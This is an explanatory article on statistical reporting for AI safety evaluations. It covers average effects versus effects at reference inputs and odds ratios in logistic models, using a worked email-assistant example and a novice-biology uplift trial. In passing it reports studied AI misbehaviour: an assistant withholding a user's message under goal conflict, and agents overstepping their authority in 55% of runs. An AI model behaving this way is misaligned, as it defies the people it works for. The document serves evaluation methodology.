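# How AI evaluations should report the effect of a risk factor when the model's response is nonlinear: averages over prompts and effects at reference inputs

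## Why a risk factor has no single effect when the response is nonlinear

AI safety evaluations measure how often a language model does something its developers or users would not want, and under what conditions. Evaluators often run the same task with and without an added condition, such as an instruction that gives the model a goal at odds with the user's request, and compare how often the model misbehaves. The added condition is a *risk factor*, something the evaluator varies because it may change how often the model responds harmfully. Readers want to know how large the factor's effect is.

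That question often has no single answer, because the effect differs from prompt to prompt. A condition can barely change the model's behaviour on a routine request but change it a great deal on a request where the model was already close to misbehaving. An evaluator who wants to publish one figure has to choose how to summarise these effects, and reasonable summaries of the same data can differ several-fold. Statisticians in medicine, economics and political science met this problem long before AI evaluators did, mostly while using logistic regression, which evaluators now use too.

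For example, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 factors across 11 test environments and 23 language models. In one environment, an AI assistant drafts emails for an employee, who asks it to send a message opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The behaviour under study is failing to send that message. One factor is goal conflict, meaning that the environment sets the AI's values against those of the humans. Another language model judges whether the behaviour occurred in each run, using a written description of the behaviour.

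Language models' output is usually somewhat random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless response on one run and a harmful one on the next. The *harm rate* of a prompt is the probability that the judge marks the model's response to it as harmful or unsanctioned. The *baseline* is the harm rate when the risk factor is absent. The *percentage-point effect* is the harm rate with the factor present minus the baseline. If the factor raises a prompt's harm rate from 2% to 5%, the effect is 3 percentage points, even though the harm rate has more than doubled.

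### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. At a harm rate of 20%, the odds of harm are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one harmful response for every four harmless ones. The *odds ratio* of a risk factor is the odds of harm with the factor divided by the odds without it.

An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. *Odds Ratios* (Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski, 2018), a short guide for readers of the medical journal JAMA, gives three rises in probability that each have an odds ratio of about 2: from 0.5% to 1%, from 33% to 50%, and from 67% to 80%. Only the first rise doubles the probability. The three rises are 0.5, 17 and 13 percentage points. The odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are nearly equal for rare outcomes, but the gap between them becomes a more serious problem once the baseline passes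 about 10%.

The *log-odds* of harm are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the harm rate. A harm rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, since the odds are 1. Lower harm rates have negative log-odds: about −2.2 for 10%, −4.6 for 1% and −6 for 0.25%. To convert back, p = 1/(1 + e^−L), where L stands for the log-odds. Adding a number to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a factor that adds 2 has an odds ratio of e², about 7.4. (Usage varies here. Norton and colleagues write "log odds" for the logarithm of the odds *ratio*, which is the amount added and not the level it is added to.)

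### The logistic curve

A logistic model assumes that each condition adds some fixed amount to the log-odds. The one that Järviniemi and colleagues fit to their data comes to this:

log-odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors, each c is how much a setting contributes, and b is an intercept, the level before any factor contributes. When they pool several models and environments into one analysis, they keep the contributions the same but give each pairing of model and environment its own intercept. Each factor therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every pairing, but from a different baseline.

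Adding effects directly to percentages can give impossible results, because percentages can't go below 0% or above 100%. If goal conflict added 46 percentage points to every prompt, a prompt with a baseline of 70% would end up at 116%. Adding on the log-odds scale avoids this because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any sum converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

However, equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in the harm rate. The harm rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against log-odds, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The table below shows the effect of the same +2 shift in log-odds from different starting points.

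| Log-odds before and after | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Percentage-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.25% | 1.8% | +1.6 |
| −4 to −2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | +10.1 |
| −2 to 0 | 11.9% | 50.0% | +38.1 |
| −1 to +1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | +46.2 |
| 0 to +2 | 50.0% | 88.1% | +38.1 |
| +2 to +4 | 88.1% | 98.2% | +10.1 |
| +4 to +6 | 98.2% | 99.75% | +1.6 |

The shift has its largest effect when it moves the harm rate from one side of 50% to an equal distance on the other side. That effect is about thirty times as large as the effect at either end of the table.

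Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, give the slope of the curve at any point. For a small change in a continuous variable, the effect per unit of change is the variable's coefficient (the amount it adds to the log-odds) multiplied by p × (1 − p). The value of p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10%, and about 0.01 when p is 1%. For a factor that is either present or absent, the effect is the harm rate with the factor minus the harm rate without it. The slope can approximate this difference poorly when the shift is large. In the first row of the table, the slope would give an effect of 0.5 points, while the subtraction gives 1.6, because the curve steepens over the shift.

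The same paper derives the curve by supposing that every response has a hidden score, which is the sum of a fixed part, which depends on the prompt and the conditions, and a random part. The response is harmful when the score is above zero. If the fixed part is far below zero, only an extreme random draw produces harm, so raising the fixed part by 2 makes only a few more responses harmful. If the fixed part is just below zero, a large share of responses fall slightly short of the threshold, and the same increase takes them over it. The arithmetic holds even if no such score exists inside a language model.

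Researchers often look for differences in an effect by adding an *interaction term* to the model. This is the product of two variables, and its coefficient lets the effect of one change with the level of the other. In a straight-line model without this term, the effect is the same for everyone, but in a logistic model it varies with or without the term. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2012), in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, illustrate this with a model of a yes-or-no outcome that depends on age and sex. Sex shifts the S-curve sideways, so a man and a woman aged 20 have different probabilities of the outcome, and an extra year of age changes those probabilities by different amounts. Their formula for how one variable's effect changes with another has a part that remains even when the interaction coefficient is zero. An evaluator who finds no interaction on the log-odds scale has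 therefore not shown that the percentage-point effect is uniform. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues stress that the same issues apply to every nonlinear model.

### The 90/10 example

Suppose, for example, that an evaluator tests an email assistant on 100 prompts. Ninety are ordinary requests, on which the assistant almost never does anything unsanctioned. The other ten are borderline because they give the assistant both an opportunity and some reason to withhold a message. The risk factor is goal conflict, and it adds 2 to the log-odds of harm on every prompt.

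| | Ordinary prompts | Borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 90 | 10 |
| Log-odds without the factor | −6 | −1 |
| Baseline harm rate | 0.25% | 26.9% |
| Log-odds with the factor | −4 | +1 |
| Harm rate with the factor | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| Percentage-point effect | +1.6 | +46.2 |

The log-odds are −6 + 5B + 2F, where B is 1 for a borderline prompt and 0 for an ordinary one, and F is 1 when the factor is present. The formula has no interaction term, yet the factor's effect on the probability is almost 45 percentage points larger on borderline prompts than on ordinary ones.

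Here are three ways to turn this into one number.

- **The average effect.** Compute the effect for each of the 100 prompts and take the mean: (90 × 1.55 + 10 × 46.2)/100 = 6.0 points. Across the whole set, the mean harm rate goes from 2.9% to 8.9%. The ten borderline prompts supply 4.6 of the 6.0 points.
- **The effect at the average input.** Average the prompts first and compute the effect once. The mean log-odds are 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−1) = −5.5, a harm rate of 0.4%. Adding 2 gives −3.5, a harm rate of 2.9%, and the effect is 2.5 points.
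- **The effect at the most common prompt.** Ninety of the prompts are ordinary, and the effect on an ordinary prompt is 1.6 points.

The largest of these figures is almost four times the smallest, yet each is the correct answer to a different question. None involves sampling error or a badly fitted model. But the effect is 1.6 points for ninety of the prompts and 46.2 points for the other ten, so no prompt in the set has an effect of 6.0 or 2.5 points.

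Whether borderline or ordinary prompts are more sensitive to goal conflict depends on the measure. Borderline prompts are far more sensitive in percentage points, but ordinary prompts are more sensitive as a ratio of harm rates, because their harm rate rises about sevenfold, compared with 2.7-fold for borderline prompts. The odds ratio is 7.4 for both.

The gap between 6.0 and 2.5 comes from the order of two operations. Hanmer and Kalkan (2013) compare the two calculations in *Behind the Curve*, an article on how political scientists report such models. One calculates a single effect with every variable set to its mean, while the other calculates an effect for each case and then averages those effects. The results are the same on a straight line but generally differ on a curve, where the positions of the cases determine which is larger. By Hanmer and Kalkan's approximation, the average case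 gives the larger effect over most of the range of probabilities. In the 90/10 example, the mean of the individual effects is larger because the mean log-odds of −5.5 fall on the flat lower end of the curve, while the few prompts that contribute most to the average lie on its steep part.

Real data can show the same spread. In a tutorial for the University of Virginia Library, Clay Ford works through a logistic model of diabetes in 10,335 respondents to a US health survey, with race, sex and age as variables and no interaction terms. The model applies the same odds ratio to everyone, 2.05 for Black respondents compared with others. Ford computes each respondent's probability of diabetes twice, once with race set to Black and once with it set to not Black, leaving age and sex unchanged. The difference between the two probabilities averages 4.0 percentage points, but it ranges from 0.6 to 10.8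 points across respondents and is below 3.2 for half of them. Age accounts for most of the spread. In this model diabetes is rare among the young, and the effect is 0.6 points at age 20 and 8.8 points at age 70.

### Three standard summaries

Medical statisticians have a settled list of ways to report a percentage-point effect from a logistic model. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2019), in *Marginal Effects*, a companion guide in JAMA, begin from the point that no single effect holds for a whole sample, so the analyst must choose how to present it. ("Marginal effect" is the statisticians' general term for the change in probability that goes with a change in one variable.) They describe three choices:

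1. The average across all the people in the data, which they call the most common practice. Applied to prompts, this is the average effect, 6.0 points in the 90/10 example.
2. The effect with every other variable set to its mean. This is the effect at the average input, 2.5 points in the example.
3. The effect for an individual with a specific set of characteristics, such as a pregnant patient with diabetes. For an AI evaluation this is the *effect at a stated input*, one named combination of conditions. In the example it is 1.6 points for an ordinary prompt without further complications, and 46.2 for a borderline one.

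Setting categorical variables to their means may describe an impossible case, such as Norton and colleagues' example of a person who is "50% pregnant". The 90/10 example has the same problem, because log-odds of −5.5 correspond to a prompt that is one-tenth borderline, and the evaluator never ran such a prompt. Norton and colleagues also advise reporting the baseline risk alongside whichever summary the analyst picks. An effect of one percentage point may look small against a baseline of 80% and large against a baseline of 2%.

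Fields have differed in which calculation they use. Hanmer and Kalkan reviewed the 2006 volumes of three leading political science journals and found that 68% of the articles using models of this family computed effects for the average case, while 1% averaged over the observed cases. In another 15%, it was unclear how the figures had been calculated. If a report on the 90/10 example left this out, a reader given only "2.5 points" or "6.0 points" could not tell which calculation produced the figure.

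Recent statistical software requires the analyst to choose explicitly. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (Feltham, 2026) describes a Julia package with two separate commands. The *population* command averages over the observed cases, while the *profile* command computes the effect at particular combinations of values, either the sample means or a reference profile that the analyst specifies. The two commands return the same effect for a linear model without interactions, but the distinction matters for a logistic model whatever variables it contains. Of the three summaries in the JAMA guide, one is a population summary and the other two are kinds of profile. A *reference point* is the input, or combination of settings, at which the profile effect is computed, and a *population of prompts* is the weighted set of inputs that an average describes.

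Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024), in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and Python*, break this choice into several decisions, including which quantity to compute (a difference, a ratio, an odds ratio), at which values of the other variables to compute it, and whether to combine the results into one figure or report them separately. These decisions are independent. An evaluator could average differences over a population, report a ratio of harm rates for one named prompt, or list the effect for each type of prompt separately.

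### Four views on what to report

Most disagreements about reporting a risk factor come down to different answers to those questions, and four positions recur.

To average over a population of prompts, the evaluator computes the risk factor's percentage-point effect on each prompt and reports the mean. Norton and Dowd generally prefer this summary to odds ratios.

An evaluator can report the effect at one stated or typical combination of input conditions. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues recommend reporting the effect either for a representative case or as an average over the sample.

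An evaluator can report an odds ratio, which is the multiplicative change in the odds of harm. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this more principled and more informative than a difference in rates.

The evaluator can report the harm rate for each combination of conditions instead of a single effect. For example, *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents rarely overstepped their authority when they had only lost sight of their restrictions or only had an unauthorised action available, but did so in 55% of runs when both conditions held.

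## The case for averaging over a population of prompts

The main argument for the average effect is that multiplying it by the number of interactions in which the risk factor is present gives the expected number of harmful responses the factor adds. In the 90/10 example, goal conflict has an average effect of 6.0 percentage points, so its presence in a million conversations would add about 60,000 harmful responses, raising the total from about 29,000 to about 89,000.

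The multiplication works because expected counts add up. Each use of a prompt with a harm rate of 26.9% contributes 0.269 harmful responses on average, and each use of one with a rate of 0.25% contributes 0.0025. The sum over a million conversations is the expected total, however widely the harm rates vary and whether or not the responses are independent. The other two summaries from the 90/10 example can't be scaled up this way. Multiplying a million by the effect at the average input, 2.5 points, would give about 25,000 extra harmful responses, and using the effect on the most common prompt would give about 15,500.

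Anyone planning for a total, such as a company estimating how many incidents its staff must review, therefore needs the average effect or an equivalent. The prediction holds only if the million conversations have the same mix of prompts as the test set. It also counts one response per conversation and treats all harmful responses as equally bad.

### Computing the average effect

For a set of n prompts, the formula is:

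average effect = (1/n) × Σ [pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)]

Here pᵢ(1) is the harm rate of prompt i with the factor present, pᵢ(0) is its harm rate with the factor absent, and Σ is the sum over all n prompts. If some prompts are more common in use than others, a weight for each prompt replaces 1/n.

An evaluator who has fitted a logistic model can compute this as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the runs, with the risk factor and the features of the prompt as variables. In the 90/10 example, the only such feature is whether the prompt is borderline.
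2. Set the factor to "present" for every prompt, leave everything else about the prompt unchanged, and use the model to predict its harm rate.
3. Do the same with the factor set to "absent".
4. Subtract the second prediction from the first for each prompt.
5. Average the differences.

The result also needs an interval. Hanmer and Kalkan mention three ways to get one: the delta method, which works from the slopes of the formula; the bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data; and simulation. Gelman and Pardoe use simulation in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components* (2007). They draw perhaps 100 or 1,000 plausible sets of coefficients from a distribution that reflects the uncertainty in the fitted model. They repeat the averaging with each set, and the standard deviation of the resulting averages is the standard error. The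 cases stay fixed, so this standard error covers uncertainty about the coefficients but not about whether the cases represent a wider population.

That omission matters in AI evaluations because evaluators usually run each prompt many times. Suppose an evaluator runs each of the 100 prompts in the 90/10 example 20 times with the factor and 20 times without it, for 2,000 runs per condition. The average effect is 6.0 points in every row of the table below, but the interval depends on how the evaluator treats the repeated runs.

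| Treatment of the runs | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 prompts are fixed, and only the model's responses vary | 0.5 | 5.0 to 7.1 |
| Every run counts as a separate, unrelated prompt | 0.7 | 4.6 to 7.5 |
| The 100 prompts are a random sample from a larger population | 1.4 | 3.2 to 8.8 |

The middle row is the easiest to compute, but its standard error is too large for a claim about these 100 prompts and too small for a claim about the population they came from. In the last row, most of the uncertainty comes from the chance that another sample of 100 would contain, say, 6 or 14 borderline prompts instead of 10. Ten times as many runs per prompt would reduce the standard error in the first row to about 0.2 points but would barely change the one in the last row. Reducing that one substantially would require more prompts.

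To get an interval of the last kind, the evaluator can bootstrap whole prompts, keeping all the runs of each prompt together. The evaluator can also fit a statistical model with *random effects*, which gives each prompt its own level of harm, estimates how much those levels vary, and can then simulate prompts that the evaluator never tested.

### Randomised factors need no model

An evaluator who controls the risk factor can often estimate its average effect without fitting a statistical model. In the 90/10 example, running every prompt with and without goal conflict gives harm rates of 8.9% and 2.9%. The difference of 6.0 percentage points equals the average effect, because the difference between two means over the same prompts is the mean of the differences.

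Random assignment gives the same result on average. If a coin flip decides whether each run includes the factor, the two groups of runs contain the same mix of prompts apart from chance. The harm rate in runs with the factor then estimates the mean of pᵢ(1), and the harm rate in runs without it estimates the mean of pᵢ(0). This argument does not depend on the shape of the logistic curve or on which prompt features the evaluator recorded.

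The plain difference fails when the factor arises by itself, as it might in logs of real use. Suppose that goal conflict occurs in 80% of the borderline prompts but only 20% of the ordinary ones. The 26 prompts with goal conflict include 8 borderline prompts and have a harm rate of 23.7%, while the 74 without it include only 2 and have a harm rate of 1.0%. The difference is almost 23 points, nearly four times the true average effect of 6.0 points, because it mixes the effect of goal conflict with the difference between the two types of prompt. The five-step procedure would recover the true effect by comparing each prompt with itself, with and without goal conflict, if the model includes prompt type. If the logs don't record what makes a prompt borderline, the procedure can't correct for it.

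Averaging also fails for some ways of collecting data. Norton and colleagues warn that a simple logistic model cannot give a meaningful percentage-point effect from a *case-control study*, in which researchers choose people according to whether the outcome has already happened. An evaluator who gathers 500 flagged transcripts and 500 harmless ones has the same problem, because the 50% harm rate comes from how the transcripts were chosen.

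### The defence in political science and statistics

Hanmer and Kalkan argue for averaging over observed cases because political scientists state theories about populations, such as the American electorate, and draw samples that represent them. Hanmer and Kalkan think the reported effect should therefore be about the population too. They know of no study that begins by describing the average case in its sample and explaining why that case matters. The same could be said of an email assistant's evaluation, since evaluators don't assemble 100 prompts to learn about a prompt that is one-tenth borderline.

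Their main example is a model of how Americans voted in the 2004 election between George W. Bush and John Kerry. The average case, after rounding, is a 48-year-old white woman with moderate politics, no party, an associate's degree and an income of $45,000 to $50,000, who thinks the economy has stayed the same and mildly disapproves of the Iraq war. No respondent in the survey fits this description. Changing her view of the economy from "the same" to "somewhat worse" moves her probability of voting for Bush by 17 percentage points. Making the same change for every respondent and averaging the effects gives 4 points.

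Hanmer and Kalkan also compare predicted levels of support. The average case has a 60% probability of voting for Bush, while the mean probability across respondents is 51%, which matches his share of the popular vote. The match mainly indicates that the survey was representative, because a model of this kind reproduces the overall rate in its own sample almost automatically. But the comparison illustrates why averaging over respondents suits questions about totals, since the 60% figure would have predicted the wrong number of votes.

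They also make a statistical argument. In simulations with 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 observations each, misspecifying the model often affected estimates for the average case more than it affected averages over the observed cases. This happens because a model is least reliable far from its data, and the average case may lie where there are few or no observations.

Gelman and Pardoe reach a similar position with a more general method. Their basic quantity, the *predictive comparison*, is the change in the expected outcome when one input changes and all the others stay the same, divided by the size of that input's change. For a factor that is either present or absent, this is the percentage-point effect on one prompt. They then average it over a distribution of the other inputs and over the uncertainty in the coefficients. Their estimator for such a factor gives more weight to cases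 with many similar cases in the data. With equal weights, it reduces to the formula above.

They use two invented datasets to show that the effect at a central value can overstate or understate the average effect. In the first, the cases cluster at both ends of the S-curve, where the factor barely changes the probability, so the average effect is 3 points. The mean of the inputs falls in the steep middle of the curve, where there are no cases, and the effect there is 24 points. An AI evaluation could look like this if half its prompts almost never led to harm and the other half almost always did. In the second dataset, the effect at the mean is 3 points and the average effect is 11, so the effect at the mean understates the average, as in the 90/10 example.

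Gelman and Pardoe also applied the method to the sentencing of 8,446 people convicted of felonies in 39 US counties. Compared with a reference group of lesser offences, a conviction for murder, rape or robbery raised the probability of a prison sentence by an average of 36 percentage points, and a conviction for drug possession raised it by 5. They fitted three models whose different structures make their coefficients hard to compare directly. The average effects of individual characteristics were similar in all three, but those of county characteristics differed. The model that ignored the grouping of people into counties gave smaller county effects with smaller standard errors, and the effect of unemployment changed sign. Evaluators who vary conditions at the level of a whole test environment should expect the same problem if their model ignores which runs share an environment.

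Both pairs of authors attach caveats to averaging. Hanmer and Kalkan point out that the change in the factor has to be realistic. Hardly anyone moves from strong Democrat to strong Republican, so an average over such moves describes something that rarely happens. They suggest examining a smaller change or averaging only over the cases where the change is plausible. An evaluator might likewise leave out prompts to which a goal conflict can't sensibly be added. A later paper, *Behind the curve and beyond*, refines the choice of these hypothetical values. Gelman and Pardoe offer the average as a complement to the coefficients and agree that no method fits every problem. In a 2024 blog post, *average predictive comparisons*, Gelman recalls that the two of them looked for general rules and found no easy answers.

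### A worked report: AI help for biology novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average effect in both ways, with a plain difference and with a statistical model. The trial tested whether access to large language models helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to producing viruses. Its participants correspond to prompts, access to the models to the risk factor, and success at a task to a harmful response.

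The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks without human guidance. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus.

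Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Because assignment was random, the difference of −1.4 percentage points estimates the average effect without a statistical model, but the estimate is very imprecise. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

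After seeing how few participants had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a set of Bayesian logistic models to the results of all five tasks and chose one by cross-validation, which tests how well each model predicts data left out of the fitting. The chosen model has random effects for participants' skill and estimates a separate effect of language models for each task, with each estimate also drawing on data from the other tasks. They used it to simulate successes and failures for each participant and task, with and without language models, and took the ratio of the simulated success rates. The ratio was 1.32 for the core tasks. They then simulated participants and tasks that were not in the trial, which gave a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that the ratio is above 1 is 85.5%.

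Hong and colleagues describe 1.42 as the effect on a "typical" reverse-genetics task, but they calculated it by averaging over a simulated population. They estimated the variation between people using data from 153 novices in the Boston area, and the variation between tasks using only five tasks. An evaluator who wanted to generalise from 100 prompts to the prompts that users will send could use random effects in the same way, with prompts in place of participants.

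The figure is a poor guide to the effect on skilled participants, such as trained biologists, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit in cell culture depended on nonverbal reasoning, prior biology experience or prior use of language models, and found no clear evidence that it did. However, they had limited data, and they tested for interactions on the log-odds scale. An effect that is the same for everyone in log-odds can still differ between people in percentage points.

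The average effect also doesn't predict the effect on a single task. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models. In molecular cloning, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. A policymaker worried about the most capable novice, or about the one task that language models make much easier, would need an estimate for that person or task. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their results as a worst case. The trial also used language models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably stronger.

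The headline figure is a ratio, so converting it into a count requires a baseline. A 1.42-fold increase adds about 28 successes per thousand attempts if the baseline success rate is 6.6%, and about 230 if it is 55.3%. Reporting the average difference from the same simulations would have given the average number of additional successes per thousand attempts.

### When the average describes no prompt

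Critics of averaging object that the average may not describe any individual case. In the 90/10 example, no prompt has an effect near 6.0 points. The ten borderline prompts account for about 46,000 of the 60,000 extra harmful responses, or 77%. A developer who applied the 6-point average to individual requests would overestimate the effect on a normal request almost fourfold and underestimate the effect on a borderline request nearly eightfold.

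David Kent and Rodney Hayward made this argument about clinical trials in *American Scientist* in 2007. According to the summary in *There are no average patients* (2007), a medical blog post, they argued that averages hide differences between individuals, so trials should sort patients by risk and report results for each level of risk. The reasoning resembles that of the 90/10 example. If a drug prevents a quarter of deaths at every level of risk, it lowers a 20% risk of dying by 5 percentage points and a 1% risk by a quarter of a point. A few high-risk patients can then account for most of the average benefit. In a panel discussion reported in the National Academies' *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019), Kent and others discussed statistical models that separate patients by risk to predict an individual's likely outcome.

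The consequences are worse if the treatment also does harm. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) considers a hypothetical treatment that cuts the risk from the disease by 25% but causes serious harm in 2 patients out of 1,000. A patient whose risk is 20% gains 4.8 percentage points on balance, while a patient whose risk is 0.4% loses 0.1. A trial can show a clear average benefit even though the treatment is bad for some of its patients.

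A risk factor in an AI evaluation could also raise the harm rate on some prompts and lower it on others. An instruction to pursue a goal at all costs might do this, perhaps by making the model more suspicious of some requests. If the factor added 9 points to the harm rate on half the prompts and subtracted 9 points on the other half, the average effect would be zero. Gelman and Pardoe recognise this possibility and suggest averaging the sizes of the effects without their signs, or plotting how the effect varies. Averaging the sizes would show that the factor matters, but the result would no longer predict the net change in harmful responses, which would be zero.

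Defenders of averaging reply that an average is meant to describe a population, not an individual. In *Evidence-Based Medicine, Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects, and the Trouble with Averages*, Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004) criticize how doctors use averages, but their objection is to applying "global evidence" to "local problems". Kucharski, in *The popularity of the average*, likewise says that average differences are useful for judging an intervention's overall effect on a population, though they are only part of the picture. For someone counting harmful responses, it makes no difference that 77% of the 60,000 come from a tenth of the prompts. The other 90 prompts aren't negligible either, because an effect of 1.6 points on each adds up to about 14,000 harmful responses.

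This reply seems right to the extent that the question is about a total. It is also stronger in AI evaluation than in medicine, because a patient in an ordinary trial receives either the treatment or the alternative, and nobody observes what the other would have done. Kent and his colleagues therefore need a statistical model of risk to estimate who benefits. An AI evaluator can run the same prompt repeatedly under both conditions and measure its effect directly. With 20 runs under each condition, the standard error for a single borderline prompt is about 14 points, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of 46 points from one close to zero. Measuring an effect of 1.6 points on one ordinary prompt would take far more runs, but the evaluator can pool the 90 ordinary prompts.

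The objection still holds when a reader applies the average to a different population. If a company's users send only ordinary requests, a million conversations with goal conflict would produce about 15,500 extra harmful responses instead of 60,000. If half of their requests are borderline, the number is about 239,000. Neither company could estimate its number from the overall average of 6.0 points alone, but both could from the averages for each type of prompt, 1.6 points for ordinary requests and 46.2 for borderline ones. *Taking distributions seriously*, a paper on interpreting nonlinear models, proposes a similar summary that averages the observed effects separately at each value of a second variable. The evaluator has already computed the effect for every prompt by step 4 of the procedure, so reporting the averages by type requires no new runs.

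## The case for reporting the effect at a stated or typical input

Many decisions about an AI system concern one situation. A hospital that wants to add an email assistant to its patient portal needs to know how often the assistant will withhold messages from the hospital's patients under the hospital's instructions. The hospital can't learn this from an average over another company's prompts. An evaluator can write down the hospital's situation, test the assistant in it with and without the risk factor, and report the difference.

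An effect reported at a stated input is also easier for other people to check. A second laboratory needs only the text of the input, the model and the settings to reproduce it. To reproduce an average effect, the laboratory also needs the full set of prompts and the weight given to each. If the weights come from real use, only the company that holds the logs knows them.

An effect measured by running the assistant on a reference input also stays the same when the test set changes. If the evaluator in the 90/10 example added another 100 ordinary prompts, the average effect would fall from 6.0 to 3.8 percentage points, even though the assistant had not changed. The effect on a borderline prompt would still be 46.2 points. This stability helps anyone comparing model versions over several years while the test set grows. An effect estimated from a fitted logistic model can still change, because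 new prompts can change the coefficients.

Direct measurement can also be precise. Running one borderline prompt 400 times instead of 20 under each condition would cut the standard error from about 14 points to about 3.

An average can be uninformative when an effect changes sign. In an example from a University of Virginia Library guide, a curve's slope averages −0.47 over 20 data points but is +7.2 at one of them. The guide concludes that the average "doesn't tell us much". Slopes at a few stated points would describe that curve better.

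The main drawback is that, unlike an average effect, the figure can't be scaled up to a total. It can also depend on wording. Users could phrase "A patient asks the assistant to forward a complaint" in hundreds of ways, and one phrasing may be unusually risky. An evaluator can run several phrasings and average the results, which turns the stated input into a small population of prompts.

### Four reference points

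Reports use words such as "typical", "average" and "representative" for at least four different inputs.

| Reference point | How the evaluator finds it | Does it exist? | Does it move with the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean of every variable | Average each variable over the test set | Often not | Yes |
| The most common input | Count the combinations of settings | Yes | Only if another combination becomes the most common |
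| A deliberately chosen profile | Name it, for a stated reason | Yes, if the evaluator can run it | No |
| The "typical prompt" of a mixed model | Set the prompt-specific term to zero | Only as a position in a fitted distribution | Yes |

Only the deliberately chosen profile has all the advantages described above. Setting every variable to its mean loses almost all of them, because the means depend on the test set as much as the average effect does.

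**The mean of every variable** is popular partly because it needs only one calculation, while an average needs one per case. Feltham thinks slow software has pushed researchers towards it. In an online guide to marginal effects, Andrew Heiss compares two R packages with different defaults. *marginaleffects* averages over the observed cases, while *emmeans* sets the variables to their means. Heiss models whether each of 168 countries has campaign finance disclosure laws. A one-point rise in a corruption index lowers the probability of such laws by 0.85 percentage points on average, but by 1.25 points at the mean.

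Even an effect "at the mean" is ambiguous when a variable is a category. In a larger model that includes world region, Heiss gets −0.96 points from *emmeans*, which averages over the regions, and −1.00 from *marginaleffects*, which fills in typical values. Only the first estimate has a 95% interval that excludes zero. Feltham's package weights each category by its share of the data, so a sample with 60% in group A and 40% in group B gives 0.6 times the effect in A plus 0.4 times the effect in B. In the 90/10 example, that rule would give 6.0 points, whereas plugging in a prompt that is one-tenth borderline gives 2.5.

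**The most common input** should be the combination of settings that occurs most often, which may differ from the combination of each feature's most common setting. Suppose every prompt in a test set has exactly one of three features: a deadline, access to a tool, or an angry user. If each feature occurs in a third of the prompts, the most common setting of each is "absent", yet no prompt lacks all three. The most common combination may also be rare. If each of ten independent features has a setting that 70% of prompts share, only 2.8% of prompts have all ten common settings.

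**A deliberately chosen profile** is an input, such as a minor's request for medical advice, that the evaluator picks because a decision depends on it, even if such inputs are rare.

**The typical prompt of a mixed model** is one whose random effect is zero. The model sets the log-odds of harm for prompt *j* to a fixed part, which depends on the conditions, plus a random effect *u*ⱼ specific to that prompt. Analysts usually assume that these effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, so a prompt with *u* = 0 has the median harm rate under those conditions. The mean harm rate can be several times higher when failures are rare, because a few risky prompts raise the mean but hardly affect the median.

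### Why the effect at the average input differs from the average effect

Let D(L) be the percentage-point effect of a fixed shift in log-odds on a prompt whose baseline log-odds are L. The average effect is the mean of D(L) over all prompts. The effect at the average input is D(M), where M is the mean of L. The two differ because D is curved.

For a shift of 2, the graph of D against L peaks at L = −1 and falls towards zero on both sides. It curves downwards around the peak and upwards further out. The curvature changes direction at log-odds of about −2.5 and +0.5, which are baselines of about 7.5% and 63%.

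Suppose half the prompts are at one point on this curve and half at another. Their average effect lies halfway along the straight line between the two points. On the dome, that line runs below the curve, so the average effect is smaller than the effect at the mean, but on a lower slope the line runs above the curve and the average effect is larger.

A standard approximation gives the size of the gap when the prompts are close together:

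average effect ≈ D(M) + ½ × D″(M) × V

V is the variance of the prompts' log-odds. D″(M) is the curvature of D at the mean, which is negative on the dome and positive on the lower slopes. For the logistic curve, D″(M) is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) with the factor present, minus the same expression with it absent, where p is the harm rate at the average input. If all the prompts have the same baseline, V is zero and there is no gap.

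The table applies a shift of 2 to three test sets.

| Baseline log-odds of the two halves | Effects on the two halves | Average effect | Effect at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 46.2 and 22.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 (at 0) |
| −4 and +4 | 10.1 and 1.6 | 5.8 | 38.1 (at 0) |
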